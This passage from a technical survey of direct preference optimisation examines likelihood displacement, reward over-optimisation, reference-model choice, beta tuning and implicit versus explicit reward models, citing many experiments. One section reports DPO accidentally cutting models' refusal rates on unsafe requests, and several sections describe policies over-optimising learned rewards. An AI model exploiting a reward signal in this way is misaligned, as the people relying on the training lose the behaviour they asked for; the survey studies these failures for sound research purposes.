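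### IPO's finite target

The margin causes trouble because RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that one beats the other. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to its reward advantage, as does raising it from 99 to 99.33 per cent, and a chance of 100 per cent requires an infinite advantage.

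Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed maximising the plain probability of winning instead, with the usual KL penalty. They called the method identity preference optimisation (IPO). Its loss for a pair is

( h − 1/(2β) )²

This loss is lowest when h is 1/(2β) and rises on both sides, so training pulls the policy back if h overshoots that target. In the example with A and B, IPO produces A 99 per cent of the time with β = 0.1, 62 per cent with β = 1 and 51 per cent with β = 10. If repeated labels split 80 to 20, the loss is lowest when h is 0.6 times the target, and with β = 1 the policy produces A 57 per cent of the time. But with one label per pair, IPO sets the same target for a near-tie as for an overwhelming preference.

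### When the chosen response also becomes less likely

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on h, which can grow while the chosen response becomes less likely. The three trained policies below have the same h, so they have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| Trained policy 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.065 |
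| Trained policy 2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.065 |
| Trained policy 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.065 |

Policy 3 produces the chosen response half as often as the reference model did, and 79 per cent of the time it writes a response that nobody rated. In 2024, several groups, including Pal and colleagues in *Smaug*, noticed that DPO training often lowers the probability of chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and worked out when it happens.

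Their simplest case is a response of one token. A language model turns the prompt into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and each token has its own vector. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If these two token vectors are similar, they mostly cancel out, and what remains may point towards some other token's vector.

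In a made-up example, the chosen token "No" has the vector (−1, 0.5), the rejected token "Never" has (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" has (1, 0.5). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 0.5), which points towards "Yes". If training moves the hidden embedding by four times this difference, the score of "No" falls by 1, that of "Never" falls by 3 and that of "Yes" rises by 3. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" were 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 before training, they become about 0.135, 0.001 and 0.864. Training has raised the odds of "No" over "Never" about sevenfold, as DPO is meant to do, but the model now mostly answers "Yes".

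Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. In each run, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, and they averaged the results over ten such prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while that of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". IPO gave similar results, so a finite target does not prevent the problem.

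For longer responses, similarity between the hidden embeddings also matters. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response, and S⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues score each pair by

S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

and their theory predicts more displacement when this score is high. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could set each one freely, which is a large simplification. They therefore tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the groups' order by score matched their order by displacement exactly. Low-scoring groups made the chosen responses more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a sign of trouble, predicted almost nothing.

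Displacement made two models less safe when Razin and colleagues tried to train them to refuse unsafe requests. Both models already refused most such requests. The researchers sampled two responses to each prompt and marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Training had made the rejected refusals less likely and compliance more likely.

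The models generated the paired responses themselves, so using freshly sampled responses does not prevent displacement and may encourage it, because the responses are so alike. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a supervised term that directly rewards the chosen response also raised them, but by less. An explicit reward model trained on the same data might have given compliance a low score whenever reinforcement learning sampled it, but Razin and colleagues did not run RLHF. They also think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, where DPO has performed well.

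### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation of explicit reward models in 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also occurs in methods without an explicit reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related method called SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

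Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Runs with a loose penalty peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost at once, while the largest model held up better. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. β clearly affected how far the policy moved under every method, so the claim that β has no effect in DPO holds only for much longer training.

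SLiC does not fit the unbounded-margin argument well. Its loss, max(0, 1 − βh), is zero once the scaled margin βh reaches 1, yet its win rates behaved much like DPO's. Removing the incentive for an infinite margin is evidently not enough. IPO's loss also penalises margins that are too large, which may be why it did better.

The DPO-style curves fitted the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had introduced for RLHF. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the predicted quality is

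R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines. The formula halved the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that the two methods fail for the same reason.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses missing from the data, because the loss does not determine their probability. For example, if two labellers disagree about y₁ and y₂ and nobody rates y₃, a policy can reach the lowest possible loss while giving y₃ nearly all the probability. In a small simulation with one preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

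Their results also show that some displacement, or loss of probability on the chosen responses, accompanies useful learning. Win rates first improved as the average of log(π / π_ref) over these responses fell, and got worse only later. Some fall is expected because the reference model has usually had supervised training on the chosen responses, so they resemble its own samples. The average is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which must fall below zero as soon as the policy changes.

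### The HH-RLHF comparison

The 2024 experiments had no RLHF runs. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with both DPO and RLHF on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset used in the first DPO experiments. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on the chosen responses. For RLHF, they trained an explicit reward model and then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. GPT-5.2 compared the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned model.

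As DPO's policies moved further from the reference model, their implicit rewards picked the preferred response in held-out pairs more accurately, but their win rates peaked and then fell. In the RLHF runs, the reward score and the win rate rose together throughout the range tested. At low KL divergence, however, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF for the same divergence.

This is not textbook overfitting, where performance on held-out data gets worse. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, but the policy's own responses change as it trains. He and colleagues also used the implicit reward to rank pairs of responses from the current policy. Its agreement with GPT-5.2 fell from 60 per cent after a fifth of a pass through the data to 55 per cent at the end of training.

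The fall in DPO's win rate is easy to overstate. The points on the curves seem to come from runs with different values of β, so they show the effect of a loose penalty more than that of long training. In the tuned DPO run, the win rate fell from 84.7 to 84.4 per cent, a drop smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 points for 1,000 comparisons. That run still finished above GRPO's 81.6 per cent and used 19 GPU-hours to GRPO's 31. However, a separate reward model scored GRPO higher, with an average over three seeds of 8.2, against 6.6 for DPO.

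Performance rose steadily in He and colleagues' RLHF runs, but the runs may have stopped before it peaked. Gao and colleagues did find a peak under RLHF, and in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO over-optimised its reward model so badly that DPO beat it.

IPO had little advantage over DPO once He and colleagues had tuned both. On HH-RLHF, the win rates were 84.5 per cent for IPO and 84.3 per cent for DPO. IPO led by 72.8 to 69.1 per cent after training on UltraFeedback, and trailed by 64.8 to 65.8 per cent after training on HelpSteer3. A developer who has the compute to search for a good β and learning rate seems to get most of the benefit of IPO's finite target while still using DPO.

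### Longer responses

Length is the best-documented feature that DPO learns to exaggerate. The implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens, so with β = 1, a gain of 0.02 per token adds 2 to the reward of a 100-token response and 6 to that of a 300-token response. Park et al. (2024) found that responses kept getting longer during DPO training after their win rate had stopped improving. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites another of their findings, that the implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. A check on held-out preference pairs would therefore miss most of the problem.

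DPO may overfit partly because it learns more from pairs that favour longer responses than from pairs that favour shorter ones. In a random sample of 1,000 pairs, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found larger DPO losses when the chosen response was the longer of the two, and DPO gives more weight to pairs with larger losses.

Length cannot explain the whole decline in quality. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty in 2024, win rates still rose and then fell, and at low KL divergence they were lower than without the penalty. Small models, and runs held close to the reference model, relied most on length. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity to change learns the simplest feature first.

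### When to stop training

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it measures only whether each margin has the right sign. Suppose the implicit reward ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly. If every margin has size 1, the average loss is 0.61. If every margin has size 5, accuracy is still 70 per cent, but the average loss is 1.51, because each misranked pair now has a loss of about 5.

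The held-out loss does reflect overconfidence, but using it to decide when to stop can end training too early. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that win rates kept improving after this loss began to rise, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one. The paper concludes that early stopping is "not an option" because nobody can monitor the win rate during training. That conclusion is too strong, since developers can save checkpoints, sample responses from each and pay for a judge. Precise estimates are expensive, however, because the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 comparisons and still 1.6 with 1,000. The early peaks in the 2024 experiments are a reason to spend some of the judging budget on checkpoints from the first quarter of the data.

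Signals that are easier to measure can narrow the choice. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found two reliable signs of over-optimisation: the combined probability of the policy's most likely next tokens shrinks, or the distribution among those tokens becomes less even. They also found that a slightly lower probability for the chosen responses tends to make output more varied and to help on unseen prompts.

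For agents that use software tools, the chosen response's probability may need closer monitoring. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations on simulated customer-service tasks. A positive implicit reward for the chosen response, meaning that the response had become more likely than under the reference model, predicted good checkpoints better than margin or accuracy did. One overfitted configuration scored 0.01 on banking tasks. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict with the summarisation results. A post has many good summaries, so probability lost by the chosen one can go to another good one, while a tool call often has only one correct form.

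Keeping β high throughout would avoid much of this monitoring. But according to work by Ye and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, when labels are noisy or come from a weak judge, a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation also blocks the large changes needed to correct mistakes from supervised fine-tuning.

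## How much does DPO depend on its reference model?

Besides limiting how far the policy moves, the reference model changes how much each preference pair counts during DPO training.

### The weight on each pair

Let Δ be the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one under the policy, and Δ_ref the same quantity under the reference model:

Δ = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)

Δ_ref = log π_ref(y⁺ | x) − log π_ref(y⁻ | x)

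Each DPO step raises Δ with a strength proportional to the weight

w = σ( β(Δ_ref − Δ) )

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, point out that every pair starts with a weight of about 0.5, because the policy usually begins as a copy of the reference model. The weight then shrinks as Δ rises above Δ_ref, regardless of whether the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability (Δ > 0).

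*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. Under the reference model the rejected response is about 20 times as likely as the chosen one, and training has cut that ratio to 2.7. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, yet the pair's weight has already fallen to σ(−2), or 0.12, an effect Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. A loss that ignored the reference model would give the pair a weight of σ(1), or 0.73.

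The severity of this problem depends on β. For whole responses, log-odds are often in the tens. Suppose Δ_ref is −50 and training has raised Δ to −20. With β = 0.1, the pair's weight is about 0.05, so it now has little effect on training. With β = 0.01, the weight is still about 0.43.

### Overriding the reference model

To see how often the reference model disagrees with the labels, Yuan and colleagues computed Δ_ref for UltraFeedback's training pairs, using three versions of Llama-3-8B. The stronger versions disagreed less often, but even the strongest, which had already had preference training, favoured the rejected response in about 45 per cent of pairs.

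Response length affects Δ_ref, so that figure doesn't measure how often the reference model judges badly. The log-odds add up over all the tokens in a response, and every extra token lowers the response's probability. If the chosen response is longer, Δ_ref will often be negative even for a reference model that writes good answers.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref in the DPO loss with max(0, Δ_ref), so the reference model counts as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response. In their example, this restores the weight to 0.73.

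HyPO also changes the value of Δ that training aims for. If many people label a pair and the true reward difference is d, DPO's loss is lowest at Δ = Δ_ref + d/β. When the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability, HyPO's loss is lowest at Δ = d/β, as if the reference model had given both responses the same probability. HyPO therefore depends less on the reference model for roughly half the data.

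Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO and HyPO, using the same starting point, the same reference model and β = 0.01. They tested both models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The win rate was 21.9 per cent with DPO and 28.5 per cent with HyPO. The length-controlled win rate, which corrects for GPT-4's bias towards long answers, was 24.3 per cent with DPO and 28.8 per cent with HyPO. The larger gain in the uncorrected figure suggests that HyPO also made answers longer. This could happen if the pairs it weights more heavily tend to have longer chosen responses.

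The paper's headline result, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, comes from a version of HyPO that uses a stronger reference model, already trained on preferences, and adds a fixed extra margin. With both changes, the length-controlled win rate for Llama-3-8B reached 34.7 per cent. Most of the gain from these changes came from the stronger reference model. The ablation does not test ordinary DPO with that reference model, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on HyPO.

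HyPO also has drawbacks. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3-8B scored 49.7 per cent when trained with the full version of HyPO and 54.7 per cent with DPO, although HyPO's average over six general tests was slightly higher. Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify label noise. When a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, DPO's training signal from that pair weakens early, while HyPO keeps training the model towards the wrong response.

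### Does DPO assume that the best policy agrees with people?

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that DPO and RLHF optimise "fundamentally different objectives" when an assumption in DPO's derivation fails. The assumption is that the best policy for the RLHF objective gives the chosen response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one.

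The best policy certainly can favour a rejected response. Its log-odds for a pair are

Δ* = Δ_ref + d/β

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.20, so Δ_ref is −3.0. If the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, then d/β is 2 and Δ* is −1.0. People prefer the chosen response 73 per cent of the time, but the best policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected one. It would favour the chosen response only if β were below about 0.33.

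The derivation still holds, because DPO puts the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry model, and that difference is β(Δ* − Δ_ref) whatever the sign of Δ*. In this example it is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which gives the correct preference of 73 per cent. If the data contained many labels for this pair in that proportion, DPO's loss would be lowest at Δ = −1.0, the same value RLHF reaches. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the substitution holds for either sign, and say they need the assumption only to show that the two methods have the same objective.

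Yang and colleagues' proof that the objectives differ starts from the best RLHF policy and makes the chosen response slightly more likely. This lowers the DPO loss, so the RLHF policy cannot be DPO's optimum. But this step counts only labels that favour the chosen response. The same step would work for a pair on which the best policy agrees with people, and would then show that DPO and RLHF are never equivalent. The half of the proof that establishes equivalence instead treats the RLHF policy as the best fit to Bradley-Terry preferences, under which some labels favour the other response. The difference they found is that one-sided labels increase DPO's margin without bound, which happens whether the reference model is good or bad.

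So the result in the example comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share. That objective penalises moving away from the reference model, which rarely writes the better response, and with β = 0.5 the gain in reward is too small to justify moving far enough to favour that response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF's best policy also favours the rejected response, but they still object that this trade-off is explicit in RLHF and not visible in DPO's loss curve. That is a fair point about monitoring, but developers can easily count the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, because the DPO loss already uses the necessary probabilities.

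Yang and colleagues report that their condition fails for 45.5 per cent of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. The average d/β is 0.20, while Δ_ref has a standard deviation of about 47, so whether the condition fails depends mostly on the sign of Δ_ref. These values also imply an average reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would prefer the chosen response only 50.5 per cent of the time at that difference, so either the labels are nearly random or the reward scores are not on the Bradley-Terry scale. With larger reward differences, the condition would fail less often.

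A good policy also may not need to rank such pairs correctly. Suppose a policy gives a one-line evasion a probability of 0.05 and each of 1,000 good essays a probability of 0.0009. It ranks the evasion above every essay but writes a good essay 90 per cent of the time.

A bad reference model can still harm DPO in practice. Yang and colleagues damaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of their preference pairs, and then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent. Their variant of DPO, which adds a larger margin for responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, reached 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent. However, the damaged model was also the starting policy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a bad reference model from that of a bad starting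 point.

They also tested a clipped reference like HyPO's on the undamaged model. It reached 23.9 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent for their variant. They did not run ordinary DPO with the same judge, so this result does not establish whether clipping improves on DPO.

### The same reference model in RLHF

RLHF would run into the same limit. It compares two responses by their reward difference minus their penalty difference, d − β(Δ − Δ_ref). In Yuan and colleagues' example, if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. Reinforcement learning then gives the policy no further push towards the chosen response, even though the policy still favours the rejected one.

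RLHF and DPO use the reference model at different stages and on different responses. RLHF fits its reward model without a reference model, so a developer who wants to change the reference model or β can keep the reward model and rerun only the reinforcement learning stage. In DPO, both are part of the implicit reward, so changing either means fitting the preferences again.

DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on recorded responses. A poor reference model therefore still affects how DPO treats every recorded pair, while a good one gives less protection than it would in RLHF, especially when the recorded responses cover little of what the policy could write. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran RLHF with the same reference models, so the size of this difference between DPO and RLHF is unknown.

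### Choosing β and the reference model

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) ran early experiments on both choices in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained two fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback data, using each model as its own reference. One was based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, for Mistral, the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities each rank correctly.

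| β | Mistral win rate | Tulu 2 win rate | Implicit reward correct | Policy correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The best values of β were 5 to 10 times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models. But for Tulu 2, halving β from its best value of 0.02 made the model worse than it was before DPO, and halving it again made the output degenerate.

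The last column, which is relevant to premature satisfaction, shows that the policy ranked more pairs correctly as β fell. It was most accurate at β = 0.005, where the Mistral model wrote worse answers than at 0.1. Correct ranking by probability is therefore a poor target in itself, and HyPO's improvement on that measure, from 55.9 to 60.4 per cent, is weaker evidence than its win rates.

Liu and colleagues also found that, among common tokens, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-response token the most, and a smaller β lowered it further. This helps to explain why weakly penalised policies write longer answers. A penalty on whole responses can allow extreme changes to a few tokens.

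They then replaced the reference model with a stronger one. The Mistral model reached 20.3 per cent with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its reference, up from 16.3, but only 15.4 with the much stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Tulu 2 did the opposite. It improved slightly to 11.2 per cent with the Llama reference and fell to 7.9, below its starting point, with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model has to be similar to the policy, perhaps by sharing a base model or training data, but four combinations are too few to establish that.

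The Mistral result may come more from imitating a stronger model than from using preferences better. It required β = 1, a hundred times the best value with the original reference. At that setting, DPO mainly trains the policy to reproduce the stronger model's log-odds. The stronger model scored 20.6 per cent, so a developer who had it could have used it directly.

### Moving the reference model

Another approach, TR-DPO, updates the reference model during training. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes a soft update, which moves the reference model a little towards the policy at every step, and a hard update, which replaces it with the current policy after a set number of steps. A hard update resets every pair's gradient weight to 0.5, so the policy again learns from pairs on which DPO had nearly stopped training.

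Moving the reference model also lets the policy move further. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20, a full round of training moves the log-odds from −3 to −1. If the resulting policy becomes the reference model, a second full round moves them to +1, so the response people prefer is now the more likely one. More generally, each full round multiplies the probabilities by a factor of e^(r/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as a single round with β/k. Moving the reference model is therefore partly a gradual way of lowering β.

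*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* reports that updating the reference model during training reduced over-optimisation, though one might expect it to do the opposite. It found that DPO and IPO with a fixed reference raised the probability of responses outside the data, while the versions with a moving reference lowered that probability and made chosen responses more likely.

Label noise can reverse some of the gains from updating the reference model between rounds of training. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds on Anthropic's helpfulness data. After each round, the policy generated new responses, a reward model ranked them, and the latest policy became the reference model. With clean labels, the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model rose from 58.2 to 62.0 and then 63.9 per cent. When Fu and Xue flipped 10 per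 cent of the labels at random, it rose from 56.8 to 61.5 and then fell to 59.7 per cent. On prompts from UltraFeedback, which differ from the training prompts, it fell from 57.4 per cent in the second round to 51.1 in the third.

Fu and Xue argue that errors from one round pass into the next through the reference model. When they used a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference, the third round reached a win rate of 68.4 per cent with 10 per cent noise. The average also raised the final win rate with clean labels from 63.9 to 70.8 per cent, so its advantage cannot come only from resisting noise. They did not test repeated rounds with the original reference model, which would show whether updating it between rounds had caused the decline.

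Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, first trains a model with DPO or another method, then restarts from the original model and uses the trained one as the reference. Pairs therefore have different weights as soon as the second round of training begins. With β = 0.1, a pair whose log-odds are 30 higher under the reference than under the policy has a weight of 0.95, and a pair whose log-odds are 20 lower has a weight of 0.12. Across Llama and Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Pre-DPO produced average gains of 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

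Pan and colleagues credit Pre-DPO's gains to better weighting, because the guide gives more weight to pairs that the policy can learn and less to those that conflict with the rest. HyPO does almost the reverse, adding weight where the reference model disagrees with the label. A simpler explanation may be that both methods let the policy move further from the original model. Pre-DPO has the same ideal end point as a second round with a hard update, because the best policy depends on the reference model and not on where training starts. But Pan and colleagues searched for the best β for every method, so their gains probably don't come only from a weaker penalty.

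### Removing the reference model

The simplest way to drop the reference model is to train on −log σ(βΔ). Liu and colleagues tried this with the Mistral model. Even with the best β, the win rate was 12.8 per cent, against 16.3 for DPO, and the answers were twice as long. They proved that this loss corresponds to RLHF with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün saw reinforcement learning over-optimise in that setting.

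Successful methods without a reference model therefore restrain the policy in some other way. ORPO adds a supervised loss on the chosen responses. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens, |y|, and requires a minimum gap γ:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

Dividing by length removes the reward for adding tokens, and the SimPO loss works directly on the probabilities from which the model samples.

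ORPO at first scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with 14.7 per cent against 13.4 for an existing DPO model trained with β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues then chose a better β, and DPO scored 16.3. In Yang and colleagues' later comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO led ORPO by 25.1 to 17.3 per cent.

SimPO has performed better. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from Yuan and colleagues' main comparison, which uses HyPO with both of its additions.

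| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 32.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

Every alternative beats DPO here. HyPO's one-line change alone scores 28.8 per cent on the Llama-3-8B base model, which would put it behind both SimPO and TR-DPO. DPO may also be at a disadvantage because Yuan and colleagues tried only two values of β for it and chose between settings by held-out loss, which does not reliably predict win rates.

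Yang and colleagues found a much smaller gap on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where SimPO scored 25.9 per cent and DPO scored 25.1 per cent. Their DPO score is almost 16 points below the one in the table for the same model and benchmark. When two groups' versions of DPO differ this much, a lead of a few points for any of these methods is weak evidence that it is better.

Training without a reference model can also weaken a model's existing abilities. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, SimPO lowered the Llama-3-8B instruct model's score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, from 77.3 to 72.5 per cent, while DPO lowered it only to 76.4. For the other three starting models, the scores after SimPO were within about a point of those after DPO.

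## Does DPO's implicit reward judge new responses as well as an explicit reward model?

A DPO-trained policy's implicit reward can score any response. Developers can use these scores to pick the best of several samples or to label new pairs for online DPO. If the scores were as reliable as an explicit reward model's, developers wouldn't need a separate reward model for these tasks. Researchers usually test reliability by measuring accuracy on unseen preference pairs, where random guessing gives 50 per cent.

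Explicit reward models usually judge unfamiliar responses better than DPO's implicit reward does. The main exceptions are in code and mathematics, where the implicit reward has sometimes done much better.

### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, they trained an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward on the same preference pairs. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on pairs from five others. These always included Reddit summaries, long answers to questions (WebGPT) and a second collection of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4 (Nectar).

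The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Trained on | Own dataset, implicit | Own dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On familiar data, neither reward was consistently more accurate, and both averaged about 77 per cent accuracy. On the other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate for all nine combinations of model and training data, by 1.0 to 4.9 points. Lin and colleagues report that, across all their tests on shifted data, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 points on average and 7 points at worst.

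These datasets differ in their prompts, responses and often their labellers, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, both judged by the same labellers. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from two versions of Llama-3-8B, labelled by GPT-4. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model in both tests.

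However, the result depends on the training data. Lin and colleagues also used RewardBench, a collection of difficult pairs for testing reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. When they trained Gemma-2B on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored 60.1 per cent overall and the explicit reward model 56.3. On reasoning, the implicit reward scored 73.6 and the explicit reward model 62.0. When they trained it on UltraFeedback instead, the explicit reward model scored higher on reasoning, with 83.0 against 71.7.

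A gap of a few points can matter when the reward labels new training data. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of online DPO on Gemma-2B with each reward. Ordinary DPO had brought the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 10.1 per cent. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward model and 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward.

### How much is due to the reference model?

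Unlike an explicit reward, an implicit reward adds up a score for each token and subtracts the reference model's log-probability. To separate the effects of these two differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of reward, log π(y | x), which uses no reference model. They trained all three from the same fine-tuned Pythia model on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries.

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to convert each reward into preference probabilities, then compared the probabilities given to the labels of held-out pairs. The explicit reward model did best, followed by the reference-free reward and then DPO's reward. Scoring by token therefore made the reward worse, and subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities made it worse still.

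Swamy and colleagues found the same ranking when they used best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, with increasing values of N. They drew samples from the fine-tuned model and from a DPO-trained one, and used GPT-4o as the judge. DPO's reward could improve on the DPO policy's own output by filtering its samples, but the explicit reward model was significantly better at this.

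Improving how well a reward ranks responses does not guarantee that the policy will write better ones. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model produced worse answers without a reference model, and in He and colleagues' DPO runs, the win rate fell while the ranking of held-out pairs kept improving.

Swamy and colleagues found a gap even on familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found almost none. Their different measures may partly explain the discrepancy, because likelihood, unlike accuracy, penalises overconfidence.

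### What one training pair teaches each reward

Why should the two rewards differ at all, when they can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss? Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the last layer of the network. (Razin also led the 2024 work on likelihood displacement, and part of the mathematics comes from there.)

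An explicit reward model takes the hidden embedding of the prompt and the complete response, h(x, y), and computes its inner product with a learned vector u:

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

The implicit reward instead uses the embedding before each token to compute the probability of that exact token, and adds up the logarithms.

Suppose training takes one small step on a pair with prompt x, chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻. Razin and colleagues calculate how this step changes the reward of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄. They simplify by holding the hidden embeddings fixed, so that only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model the change is

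η g · h(x̄, ȳ) · ( h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) )

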